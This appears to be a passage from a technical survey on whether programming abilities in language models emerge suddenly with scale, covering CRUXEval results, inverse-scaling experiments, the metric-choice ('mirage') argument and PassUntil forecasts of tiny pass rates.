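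Nye and colleagues report a "critical model size", but only for adding numbers. They trained models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters to add numbers of up to eight digits. Models above a certain size could do it by writing out the steps, but even the largest failed without them. Wei and colleagues put the threshold at about 40 million parameters. They discuss this result under program execution, but their curve is for eight-digit addition. The 2021 experiments have no size curve for Python programs.

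*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) let researchers compare more models, using a benchmark of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. In one task the model predicts a function's output for a given input, and in the other it finds an input that produces a given output. Meta's Code Llama 34B wrote the functions. Gu and colleagues removed any that needed difficult arithmetic or many steps, so that a good programmer could solve each one in about a minute without notes. On output prediction, the Code Llama models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters scored about 36%, 38% and 41%. The choice of problems alone adds an uncertainty of about 1.5 points to each score, so the difference between the 7 and 13 billion parameter models may not be real.

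IBM's Granite models cover a wider range of sizes. *Granite Code Models* (2024) gives these scores for one attempt per problem:

| Parameters | Finding an input | Predicting the output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 30.6% | 31.4% |
| 8 billion | 36.0% | 36.1% |
| 20 billion | 39.1% | 37.5% |
| 34 billion | 43.3% | 44.8% |

Larger models did better on both tasks. Output prediction improved by 7.3 points between 20 and 34 billion parameters, the largest gain in the table, even though model size less than doubled. Input prediction improved by only 4.2 points over the same step. Gu and colleagues found that models that score well on one task usually score well on the other, so a real threshold in the ability to follow code would probably appear in both columns. Every model in the table also scores well above zero, so any onset came below 3 billion parameters.

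A small model's trouble with the answer format could easily make an ability seem to appear suddenly at the next size. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models on 200 CRUXEval problems, using a prompt that marks the missing output with two question marks. The Coder model with 0.5 billion parameters copied the question marks instead of giving an answer in 98.8% of cases, so it scored close to zero regardless of whether it could work out the output. The general-purpose model of the same size did this in 58.1% of cases. A curve that started with this Coder model would rise sharply at the next size, but part or all of the rise could come from learning to fill in a blank. Nye and colleagues had a similar problem when they gave their model three example traces instead of training it. The model scored roughly zero because it gave its final answer under the wrong variable name, and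 26.5% once they accepted that name.

Training made at least as much difference as size. In the Granite comparison, the 3-billion-parameter StarCoder model scored 27.0% on output prediction, while its successor of the same size, StarCoder2, scored 34.0%. That 7-point gain is slightly larger than the difference between the 3- and 20-billion-parameter Granite models. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) also reports a large improvement between the two generations at 15 billion parameters.

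The kind of training matters too. WizardCoder 34B is Code Llama 34B trained further on data generated by OpenAI's models. This training raised its score on HumanEval, which tests writing short functions, from 53.7% to 73.2%, but Gu and colleagues found no comparable improvement in its ability to predict a function's output.

Gu and colleagues found that asking models to write out their reasoning before answering also helped, though not equally for every model. GPT-4's score on output prediction rose from 63% to 81%, while Code Llama 34B's rose from about 41% to 46%. This is weak support for the claim by Wei and colleagues that written reasoning helps only sufficiently large models, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size and the two models also differ in their training.

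Later models predicted program outputs much more accurately without being larger. CWM, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta, was trained on records of running programs as well as ordinary code. *CWM* (2025) reports that it predicted 94.0% of CRUXEval outputs correctly after reasoning in English, using 1,164 tokens on average, and 88% when it wrote a line-by-line trace, using 497. Less than two years earlier, the slightly larger Code Llama 34B had reached 46% with written reasoning. Size can't explain that difference, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of execution records from other improvements in training.

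Experiments on smaller models also suggest that training affects these abilities. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to teach output prediction to CWM and to a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. Training on data about program execution beforehand improved the results for both. When CWM was also trained to solve contest problems, its two output prediction scores fell from 85.0% and 88.6% to 80.2% and 86.5%, again with no change in size. *More* (2026) trained models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to predict inputs and outputs. Average scores rose at all three sizes during training, so there is no sign that such training works only above a certain size in that range.

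The remaining errors are concentrated in problems whose correct output is a text string. In tests of CWM in *Debugging code world models* (2026), these problems made up 46% of CRUXEval but 73% of the model's wrong answers. Long programs are also difficult, because a full trace grows with every step. *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025) describes a "dynamic scratchpad" for them, in which the model keeps updating a single record of the program's state instead of writing out its whole history.

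Output prediction improved mainly because models learned from more relevant data and wrote out intermediate steps. Larger models did better within each family, but the measured gains were modest, and even the smallest models tested scored well above zero. These studies don't include execution-trained models ranging from very small to large, so a threshold below 3 billion parameters remains possible.

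### How Wei and colleagues classed programming tasks

In their 2022 paper on emergence, Wei and colleagues sorted the tasks in BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests written by many researchers, by how scores changed with model size. Two of the paper's authors looked at the curves for GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and newer PaLM models, and agreed on a class for each task. Almost all the programming tasks fell into two classes.

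| Class | Programming tasks |
|---|---|
| Smooth improvement | None that is clearly about code. The closest is working out a rule for changing lists of numbers from examples |
| Near chance until PaLM | Answering questions about the state of a program, matching code to an English description, carrying out standard computer-science algorithms |
| Flat, with no model better than chance | Program synthesis, a Python programming challenge, and two tasks on turning questions into database queries |

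Wei and colleagues named computer code as one of the categories with a large share of flat tasks, which they described as prime candidates for emergence in future models. On this evidence, programming abilities look like good examples of emergence, since some appeared suddenly and others are still absent.

Probably only the largest PaLM model beat chance on the three tasks in the middle row. PaLM came in three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues list the tasks on which the 62-billion model beat chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, and the list includes none of these three. If so, scores rose above chance somewhere between 62 and 540 billion parameters, but there was no model within that ninefold range to show whether the rise was sudden.

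The flat class is even harder to interpret, because models that failed these tasks could program. The model that Austin and colleagues tested appears to be the largest version of LaMDA, which has 137 billion parameters. Given 80 attempts at each MBPP problem, it solved about 60% of them. Yet Wei and colleagues found that no model beat chance on BIG-bench's program synthesis task. A label such as "flat" therefore describes how one group of models did on one test, and is weak evidence about programming in general.

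### When larger models do worse

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) concludes that larger models generally write correct code more often and produce fewer bugs of some kinds, although they still have trouble with the deeper meaning of code. This trend doesn't hold for every HumanEval problem, and in two experiments, greater size seemed to worsen performance on whole types of task.

In the first test, Chen and colleagues wrote solutions with a subtle bug, such as a loop that stops one step too early, for 30 HumanEval problems. They then gave Codex new problems, each preceded by three solved examples that were either all correct or all buggy. Codex wrote worse programs after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and this gap grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little.

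Chen and colleagues see this as a conflict between what the model learned to do and what its user wants. Codex learned to continue code as similar files on GitHub do, and a file with several bugs probably contains more of them. A larger model may be better at recognising and matching the quality of the code so far. They thought confusion caused by the bugs was unlikely to explain much, since GitHub contains plenty of poor code.

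The gap can widen with size while both scores rise, as long as one rises faster, so a growing gap doesn't mean that larger models wrote worse programs than smaller ones. The Codex model with 12 million parameters solved only 2% of HumanEval problems under normal conditions, and bugs in the prompt could lower a score like that by at most 2 percentage points. The gap would therefore widen somewhat with size even if buggy examples cut every model's score by the same proportion.

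Later studies show that models still reproduce bugs they may have learned in training. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) had models complete code at points where programmers had once made a mistake. The models produced the buggy version about as often as the corrected one, with rates near 50% for both CodeGen with 350 million parameters and StarCoder2 with 15 billion. These rates show no sign of a trend with size, although the models come from different families. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found that code models wrote known bugs substantially more often than the fixes, especially if only the buggy version had appeared in their training data. Neither study repeats the Codex experiment with bugs in the prompt, so it remains unclear whether the gap still grows with size in models from 2025 and 2026.

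The second experiment has a clearer inverse trend. Python lets a programmer swap the names of two built-in functions, such as "len", which measures length, and "print", which displays text. After the swap, the rest of the program has to use "print" to measure length. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, took 1,000 functions from GitHub and put such a swap before each. They then compared the probability a model gave the original code, now wrong, with the probability it gave a corrected version.

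Every model scored this way preferred the wrong version every time, so accuracy was zero at all sizes. The researchers also calculated a loss that rises as this preference gets stronger. The table shows the correlation between this loss and the logarithm of model size. A value near 1 means larger models consistently did worse.

| Model family | Correlation between size and loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.97 |
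| OPT (Meta) | 0.94 |
| InstructGPT (GPT-3 trained to follow instructions) | 0.94 |
| CodeGen, six programming languages | 0.46 |
| CodeGen, more Python | 0.10 |
| FLAN-T5 (Google) | 0.01 |
| Codex | −1.00 |

The three families with a strong inverse trend had trained mainly on ordinary text. For the CodeGen models, which had seen much more code, the loss hardly changed with size. Codex seems to improve with size, but the researchers tested only two Codex models, and two points always give a correlation of 1 or −1. The other families also include few sizes, so their exact correlations are uncertain.

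A likely explanation is that larger models learn the usual patterns of code more thoroughly, and here the usual pattern is wrong. Austin and colleagues saw a related mistake in 2021. When they asked their model for a program to find the largest number that could be formed from a list of digits, it wrote one that found the largest digit, which is a more common exercise.

This result is a reason for caution when predicting an ability from finer measurements such as loss. On the six tasks Wei and colleagues examined, loss improved before scores did. In the swap test, scores were also stuck at the bottom, but the loss of the text-trained families got worse as the models grew. Someone extrapolating that trend would have predicted that larger models of the same kind would never learn the task.

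Chat models did slightly better, though the test was different. Miceli-Barone and colleagues showed them both versions and asked which was correct, so random guessing would score 50%. Two of Anthropic's Claude models scored between 10% and 18%, and the larger one scored higher. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored below 4%, and GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5.

The closest recent evidence comes from *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), which altered CRUXEval problems by changing the inputs or by rewriting the programs without changing their meaning. Accuracy at predicting outputs fell slightly for most models on the altered problems, but it fell substantially for GPT-5.2, a frontier model at the time. This suggests that even strong models partly rely on familiar forms of code. The result doesn't show that the inverse trend persists, because the models predicted outputs instead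 of completing programs with swapped names, and a high initial score has further to fall.

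## How steady improvement can look like a jump

Many reported jumps come from scores that give no partial credit, such as exact match. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that such scores can make steady improvement look sudden, and that this explains at least some of the emergent abilities reported by Wei and colleagues and others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still lists specialised coding tasks among emergent abilities, but notes that researchers contest how suddenly they appear.

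### From single tokens to whole answers

Suppose an answer has L tokens, all of which must be right, and a model gets each one right with probability p. If errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. For an answer of 50 tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all 50 right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |

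As the model's error rate per token falls steadily from one in ten to one in a hundred, its success rate rises from almost zero to more than half.

Schaeffer and colleagues then connect p to model size. Loss is the negative logarithm of p, so p = exp(−loss). If the loss falls as a power law (N/N₀)^−α, where N₀ and α are constants for the model family, then

pass rate = p^L = exp(−L × (N/N₀)^−α) = exp(−cN^−α)

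with c standing for L × N₀^α. Taking logarithms twice gives

log(−log(pass rate)) = log c − α log N

This is a straight line in log N with slope −α. If a family of models follows this law, anyone can measure a few small models, draw the line and use it to predict the pass rate of a larger one.

However, the law doesn't always produce a jump. A longer answer moves the rise to larger models but doesn't make it any steeper on a logarithmic size axis. For any value of L, raising the pass rate from 1% to 50% requires −log(pass rate) to fall from 4.6 to 0.69, a factor of 6.6. The model therefore has to grow by a factor of 6.6^(1/α), which depends only on the exponent α.

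| Exponent α | Growth in size needed to go from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|
| 0.13 (loss of the Codex models) | 2 million times |
| 0.49 (size term in the formula by Luo and colleagues) | 50 times |
| 1 | 6.6 times |
| 10 | 1.2 times |

The pass rate rises slowly with exponents like those measured for code in general. In slides about the mirage paper, the ReFORM Reading Group (2026) at Stanford used an exponent of 10 in the same formula and got an almost vertical curve. This law would produce a real jump only if a model's loss on the particular task fell much faster with size than its loss on ordinary code.

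Large gaps between the tested sizes can also make a slow rise look like a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, with 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The last step is a 26-fold increase. With an exponent of 0.49, the pass rate would rise from 1% to 39% over that step, with no model in between to show the gradual rise.

### Testing the argument

To check their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. On answers of four or five digits, accuracy was low for the smaller models and rose sharply for the larger ones. The researchers then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. This measure, which is roughly proportional to the error rate per token, improved smoothly with model size. Since the answers were the same, the sharp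 rise must have come from the scoring.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) describes an experiment that created a jump on purpose. The researchers trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. This shows that the choice of metric alone can produce a jump, but not that it produced the jumps others had reported.

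The main evidence that the choice of metric can make steady improvement look like a jump is that more than 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had identified by hand in BIG-bench appeared under one of two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. This share is informative because BIG-bench often scores a task in several ways, not just with these two metrics. Chance may also have contributed. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, there are some 88,000 possible curves, and a few would probably look like jumps through noise alone.

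### Where programs depart from the formula

None of these experiments involved writing programs. Unit tests resemble exact match in that one wrong token can fail the whole program, but the formula's assumptions don't hold well for code.

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors are not independent. This matters less than it seems, because a model's probability of writing a particular program is always the product of its probabilities for each token, given the correct tokens before it. A more serious problem is that the formula assumes there is only one correct program and uses the average loss for every token.

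The formula greatly underestimates the pass rate of the largest Codex model. The power law that Chen and colleagues fitted gives this model a loss of about 0.50 per token. For a 50-token program, the formula then predicts a pass rate of exp(−25), or about one in 70 billion. The model's actual pass rate on HumanEval was 28.8%.

Much of the difference arises because a problem has many correct solutions. One HumanEval problem asks for a function that adds one to every number in a list. The tests accept a loop or a one-line expression, with any variable names. The pass rate is the sum of the probabilities of all correct programs, while the loss counts only the human author's version. Chen and colleagues also adjusted the sampling so that Codex chose its most likely tokens more often than their raw probabilities imply.

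The general form of the law still fits surprisingly well if L no longer stands for the length of the program. With L set to 2.5 and the loss taken from the fitted power law, the formula gives these pass rates:

| Codex model | Loss | exp(−2.5 × loss) | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 1.23 | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| 85 million | 0.95 | 9.2% | 8.2% |
| 300 million | 0.81 | 13.2% | 13.2% |
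| 679 million | 0.73 | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| 2.5 billion | 0.61 | 21.5% | 21.4% |
| 12 billion | 0.50 | 28.6% | 28.8% |

For the four largest models, the average pass rate is about what it would be if a program had two or three tokens of ordinary difficulty. The value 2.5 was chosen to match the measured scores, which average over very different problems, so it isn't a count of the decisions that determine whether a program works. It may still mean that most tokens are easy or could be replaced by others, and that only a few decisions matter. The smallest models do worse than the formula predicts.

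A similar law fits results in mathematics. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fitted −log(pass@k) on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, for models spanning about five orders of magnitude in training compute. The fitted curve is a power law in compute plus a constant, which represents failures that more compute would not remove. Allowing more attempts per problem eliminated the constant.

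There is less support for the assumption that all tokens improve together. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 290 million to 6 billion parameters in more than 110 runs, on data that included code, and tracked the loss on individual tokens in held-out text. A typical token's loss stayed high for a while, fell within a limited stretch of training and then levelled off. These drops came at different times for different tokens, many early and progressively fewer later, so the average loss fell smoothly. They found the same pattern when they varied the amount of data and the model size.

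This weakens the inference that ability improves smoothly because average loss falls smoothly. If a program depends on one difficult token that the model learns late, the pass rate could rise quickly while the average loss barely changes. Wang and colleagues measured token loss but did not test whether programs worked, so it is unclear how often this happens with real programming problems.

### Measuring how errors build up

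Chen and colleagues measured this effect more directly, using steps of a task instead of tokens. They wrote 13 simple instructions for changing text, such as converting it to lowercase or removing every third character. They then combined several instructions into one problem description and asked the largest Codex model to write a function that carried them all out in order.

The pass rate fell by a factor of roughly two to three with each added instruction, so four more instructions would cut it by a factor of 16 to 81. As Chen and colleagues point out, a human programmer who can combine two such steps should be able to combine any number. When a description mentioned several variables, the model sometimes applied an operation to the wrong one or forgot an operation.

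The results fit a model that has some chance of failing at each step, so that its chance of completing a chain is the product of its chances of getting each step right. Under that assumption, a modest improvement per step would have a large effect on long chains. If a better model got each step right 90% of the time instead of 50%, its success rate would not quite double on a single step but would rise from 3% to 59% on a chain of five. Chen and colleagues report the test for only one model size, so they did not observe such a rise.

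### Small pass rates that look like zero

Early improvement is hard to see on a test with few problems. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of solving each of the 164 HumanEval problems and gets one attempt at each. The probability that it fails all of them is 0.999^164, or about 85%. A researcher would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

In the example with 50 tokens, a model with a pass rate of 0.1% already gets 87% of its tokens right. The straight-line method also fails when a score is zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and the score can't be plotted.

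Schaeffer and colleagues dealt with this in their arithmetic experiment by generating more test questions. Every GPT-3 model, including the smallest, then did better than chance even under strict accuracy scoring. Accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each additional digit in the answer, as the formula predicts. For programming, researchers can sample many more programs per problem. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes one method that does this, PassUntil, as having effectively unlimited resolution.

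### Averaging over easy and hard problems

Combining problems of different difficulty smooths the curve further. The table shows three hypothetical problems, which require 5, 50 and 500 correct tokens.

| Chance of getting each token right | 5 tokens | 50 tokens | 500 tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% | 0% | 20% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% | 52% |
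| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 85% |

Each problem goes from almost never solved to usually solved within a single row, but the average climbs steadily. If all the problems in a benchmark were about equally hard, the average would rise sharply too. This may partly explain why early results on arithmetic, where every question in a set has the same number of digits, looked more like jumps than results on HumanEval did, since HumanEval's problems vary widely in difficulty.

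In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of smoothing when a model makes repeated attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. But earlier researchers had found that the average over many problems improves much more slowly, with −log(pass@k) falling as a power law in k.

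The average follows a power law because of the hardest problems. After many attempts, the model has solved nearly all the easy ones, so further progress comes from problems it has only a tiny chance of solving. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law k^−b if and only if the number of problems with success probability near q is proportional to q^(b−1) as q approaches zero. They confirmed the exponential law for individual problems by testing Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems. They also tested attempts to bypass models' safety training, where one model lacked this tail of very hard cases and its average did not follow a power law.

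Their data concern the number of attempts, not model size, but averaging works the same way in both cases.

### Whether partial credit measures the right thing

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper on emergence, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people want exact answers. His example is asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. An answer of 37 is closer to the correct 38 than −2.591 is, but it is still wrong, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also points out that the measure people care about may be all-or-nothing.

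The point also applies to programs, at least when nobody checks them before use. A user whose model goes from solving 0.5% of tasks to solving 61% has gained something new, however smoothly the token probabilities improved. A programmer who can repair a nearly correct program benefits earlier, so the change may be less abrupt for users than the rise in the pass rate. But this reply concerns whether the jump matters, and doesn't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation of its shape.

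A more technical difficulty is finding a form of partial credit that tracks progress towards working code. Text similarity measures such as BLEU don't do this well. When Chen and colleagues compared BLEU scores, wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues classify BLEU, too, as a sharp metric rather than the smooth measure the argument requires. This is because BLEU multiplies together the scores for matching runs of one, two, three and four words, so the standard score is zero if no run of four words matches. Even a perfect three-word answer gets zero, since it is too short to contain such a run. In their simulations, a small increase in the error rate per token made BLEU fall steeply.

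Another option is to measure the share of unit tests that a program passes. Hendrycks and colleagues reported this for APPS alongside the share of problems fully solved, which was very low. However, a program that always answers "no" can pass half the tests for a yes-or-no problem. The score could therefore rise smoothly because models learn to produce plausible output, well before they learn to solve the problem.

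In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found a related problem with the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to show that jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappear. For each question, this score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, so lower is better. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option averages 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% gets 0.75. Moving from the first to the second looks like a large improvement, even though neither model's probabilities depend on the question.

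Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the score for guessing. They suspect that only the largest model beat the equivalent score on the four tasks where Schaeffer and colleagues saw smooth improvement. Their suspicion depends on a guess about how the published scores were scaled. If that guess is right, the smooth part of those curves shows models becoming less confident in wrong answers without getting better at finding the right one.

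### Sudden changes that remain under continuous scores

Some abilities still have a clear onset when researchers use continuous scores. Du and colleagues followed models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training and tested them on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. The probability the models assigned to the correct option stayed at the level of guessing until their pre-training loss fell below a certain value, then began to rise. Snell and colleagues saw a similar onset on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, when they scored models by log-probability.

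These results rule out all-or-nothing scoring as a complete explanation, but they show a flat stretch followed by a gradual climb rather than a jump to high performance. They also come from multiple-choice tests, a format that programming problems don't use. On such tests, a model may have to learn to connect its knowledge to the letters A to D before any of that knowledge affects its score.

Wei found a further exception in BIG-bench, a task that asks for words in phonetic notation. Even the loss on the correct answers bent sharply as models grew, and several partial-credit scores rose suddenly at the same model size as the exact-match score.

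*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of sudden change at the level of single tokens. It studied Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained from ten random starting points. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next. These versions were usually 1,000 training steps apart, in a run of 143,000 steps.

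The timing of the jump varied widely between models of the same size. Larger models learned the task earlier on average. All ten succeeded at 160 and 410 million parameters, while some smaller ones never did. The jump coincided with the model learning which earlier tokens to attend to. Copying these attention patterns from the version after the jump into the version just before it recovered most of the improvement.

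This contradicts the assumption that a model's probability for each token always improves smoothly. It also means that a jump can appear on a plot against size because a small model happens to miss a skill and the next larger one happens to learn it. Comparing one model per size will then show a sudden gain, while an average over ten starting points might rise gradually. The tasks were simple text patterns, not programming problems. But writing programs constantly requires copying names from earlier in the text, so similar jumps in parts of programming ability are plausible.

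### Sharpness, predictability and cause

The argument by Schaeffer and colleagues mainly weakens the claim that abilities appear sharply. Because of it, a sudden rise in an all-or-nothing score is no longer good evidence that something changed suddenly inside the model. The rise isn't evidence against such a change either, and Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't claim that language models can't have emergent abilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, proposes a reasonable standard, by which a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump still appears when the metric, prompt or subset of problems changes, and if researchers can find a mechanism behind it. The results for Pythia come close to meeting this standard for simple text patterns. The apparent jump from the Qwen model that copied question marks instead of answering would probably disappear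 with a different prompt, and so fail the standard.

Codex pass rates on short programming problems rose gradually with model size even under strict scoring, so there was little apparent jump to explain. The argument matters more for contest problems and other tasks where small models score zero. It gives a reason to suspect that small models are improving on these tasks in ways the scores don't show, but researchers still have to measure that improvement.

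This explanation only partly weakens the claim that emergent abilities can't be predicted. If pass rates follow the derived law, they can in principle be forecast, but only from models whose pass rates are high enough to measure. Schaeffer and colleagues mostly explained curves that others had already published, which is easier than forecasting new ones. In his reply, Wei noted that nobody had been able to use the early improvement in small models' loss to predict when their scores would rise. He considered it an open question whether smooth measures could make such predictions possible.

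The formula includes the number of parameters only because the loss depends on it. Better data or longer training would raise the pass rate in the same way if they lowered the loss on the tokens that matter, so the argument doesn't establish what causes the improvement. The formula can therefore describe both a GPT model and a Codex model of the same size, using a different loss on code for each.

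## Measuring very small pass rates in weak models

A model that scores zero on a programming benchmark may be unable to solve the problems, or it may solve them too rarely for the test to detect. To tell these cases apart, Hu, Liu and colleagues had small models attempt each problem thousands of times (*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, 2023). They then used the measured pass rates to forecast a larger model's score, as OpenAI had reported doing for GPT-4.

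Schaeffer and colleagues suggested revealing hidden progress with either a smoother metric or a larger test. Hu and colleagues rejected the smoother metric because it doesn't explain a sudden rise in the strict pass rate, which is what people care about. They adapted the larger test by adding more attempts at each problem instead of more problems.

### Sampling until a program passes

Their method, PassUntil, generates and tests programs for a problem until r of them have passed. The researchers fix r in advance, usually at 1 or 2. If this takes K programs, the estimated pass rate on that problem is r/K. To prevent endless sampling, they capped K at 10,000 programs for each HumanEval problem and 100,000 attempts for each question in their other tasks.

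Suppose r is 2 and the second success comes on the 500th program. The estimate is then 2/500, or 0.4%. If the true pass rate is p, the probability of this outcome is

499 × p² × (1 − p)^498

because the first success could have come at any of the 499 earlier attempts. This probability is 0.11% if p is 0.4%, but only 0.07% if p is 0.2% and 0.06% if p is 0.8%. Setting the derivative of its logarithm, 2/p − 498/(1 − p), to zero shows that the peak is at exactly p = 2/500. The same calculation gives r/K for any r and K. This makes r/K the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of p under which the observed result is most probable.

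A maximum-likelihood estimate can still be wrong on average. A lucky early success produces a very high estimate, and unlucky runs can't balance it because an estimate can't fall below zero. When successes are rare, estimates with r = 2 average about twice the true rate. With r = 1, a true rate of 0.1% gives an average estimate of about 0.7%. This bias probably mattered little for HumanEval. The pass rates that Hu and colleagues list for two of its problems are all multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests that they generated programs in batches of 1,600 and counted every success.

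PassUntil generates fewer programs for easier problems. Getting two successes takes about four programs at a pass rate of 50% and about 2,000 at 0.1%. Calculating the pass rate from the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of a correct solution is difficult, because a problem usually has many correct solutions and a model can write the same text in different tokens. With GPT-4's vocabulary, for example, "123" can be written as one, two or three tokens.

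### Two series of small models

Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models, with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. They trained the first series on StarCoder, a collection of source code, mixed so that 30% was Python. They trained the second on a mixture of code and general text, with half as much Python. Every model got about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, so larger models also got more data.

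Small models had some ability that ordinary tests would miss. Hu and colleagues report that pass rates on the order of 10^−5, or about one success in 100,000 attempts, rose steadily as the models grew. On HumanEval, pass rates varied widely between problems.

| Parameters | Easier problem | Harder problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 billion | 0.38% | 0 |
| 0.1 billion | 5.13% | 0 |
| 0.2 billion | 35.06% | 0 |
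| 0.5 billion | 36.25% | 0.06% |
| 0.9 billion | 56.81% | 0.19% |
| 1.5 billion | 79.69% | 0.81% |

The easier problem is a rare published example of how the pass rate on a single problem changes with model size. The pass rate rose by 30 points when the model slightly more than doubled in size, then hardly changed at the next size. Fitting the exponential pass-rate law to all six values gives an exponent of about 0.8, which means the pass rate would rise from 1% to 50% as the model grew roughly tenfold. This is much faster than the rise in the Codex models' average score, but it is still spread over several model sizes.

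Models that scored zero on the harder problem may still have had some ability to solve it. Even after 1,600 failures in a row, the true pass rate could easily be 0.03%, half the first measured value above zero. The true pass rate may have been rising steadily all along.

### The forecast

Hu and colleagues forecast the scores of the models with 2.4 billion parameters by extending the curves of the smaller ones. Under the exponential law, log(−log(pass rate)) falls linearly with the logarithm of model size. They first fitted one such line to the average pass rate on all the problems. They then fitted a separate curve to each problem, extended the curves to 2.4 billion parameters and averaged the results.

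The table also includes two BIG-bench tasks without any programming: working out dates and naming films from emoji.

| Task | Training data | Actual score | Whole-set forecast | Problem-by-problem forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval | Code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Dates | Code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Films from emoji | Code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

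Separate curves work better when some problems are much easier than others. The pass rate on an easy problem stops rising as it nears 100%, while a hard problem may still be close to zero. A single curve fitted to the average can't fit both, and on HumanEval it overestimated the score for both series.

*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why the exponential law is accurate only for groups of problems with similar difficulty. The law links the pass rate on one problem to the loss on its answer, but the average pass rate can't be calculated from the average loss. If the losses on two problems are 1 and 9, the pass rates are exp(−1), or 37%, and exp(−9), or 0.01%, with an average of 18%. Putting the average loss of 5 into the formula gives only 0.7%.

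Fitting a curve to a problem is difficult when the small models almost never solve it. For these problems, Hu and colleagues used the loss on the reference solution, which can be measured even when every attempt fails. They used easier problems to estimate how loss relates to pass rate, then predicted the large model's loss on each hard problem and converted it into a pass rate. They point out that loss alone can't give a pass rate, and that problems with the same loss can have different pass rates. The method also assumes that the same relationship holds for harder problems.

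The paper's headline result, the first forecast in the table, was the most accurate of eight. It was off by 0.003 percentage points, or 0.05% of the actual score. The other three problem-by-problem forecasts were off by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19%, and the whole-set forecasts by 9% to 21%. The headline result was also partly luck, because even with 1,600 programs per problem, random variation would typically change the measured HumanEval score by about 0.03 or 0.04 percentage points, ten times the reported error. The 2.9% error on the second series is probably a better guide to the method's accuracy on HumanEval.

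The forecasts also didn't extrapolate very far. The target models had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest models used for fitting, and about 2.5 times their training compute. They were still weak at programming. Even the better one scored 6.0% on HumanEval, less than the 85-million-parameter Codex model, which had trained on about twice as much code.

The film task is more relevant to sudden jumps, because in earlier tests its scores had stayed near zero and then risen sharply. Hu and colleagues found that pass rates on this task grew steadily even among models that an ordinary test would score at zero. Their largest model had a pass rate of 0.26%, so with one attempt at each of the 41 questions, it would get every answer wrong about 90% of the time. This is good evidence that progress began before ordinary tests could detect it. But 0.26% is far below the range where scores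 had seemed to jump, so the experiment can't show whether growth stays steady there.

### Growth faster than the law allows

Other results in the same paper suggest that some abilities are harder to predict. Hu and colleagues tested their models on eight BIG-bench tasks, none of which involves writing programs. In each task, a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples. One task is to rewrite dates such as 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!.

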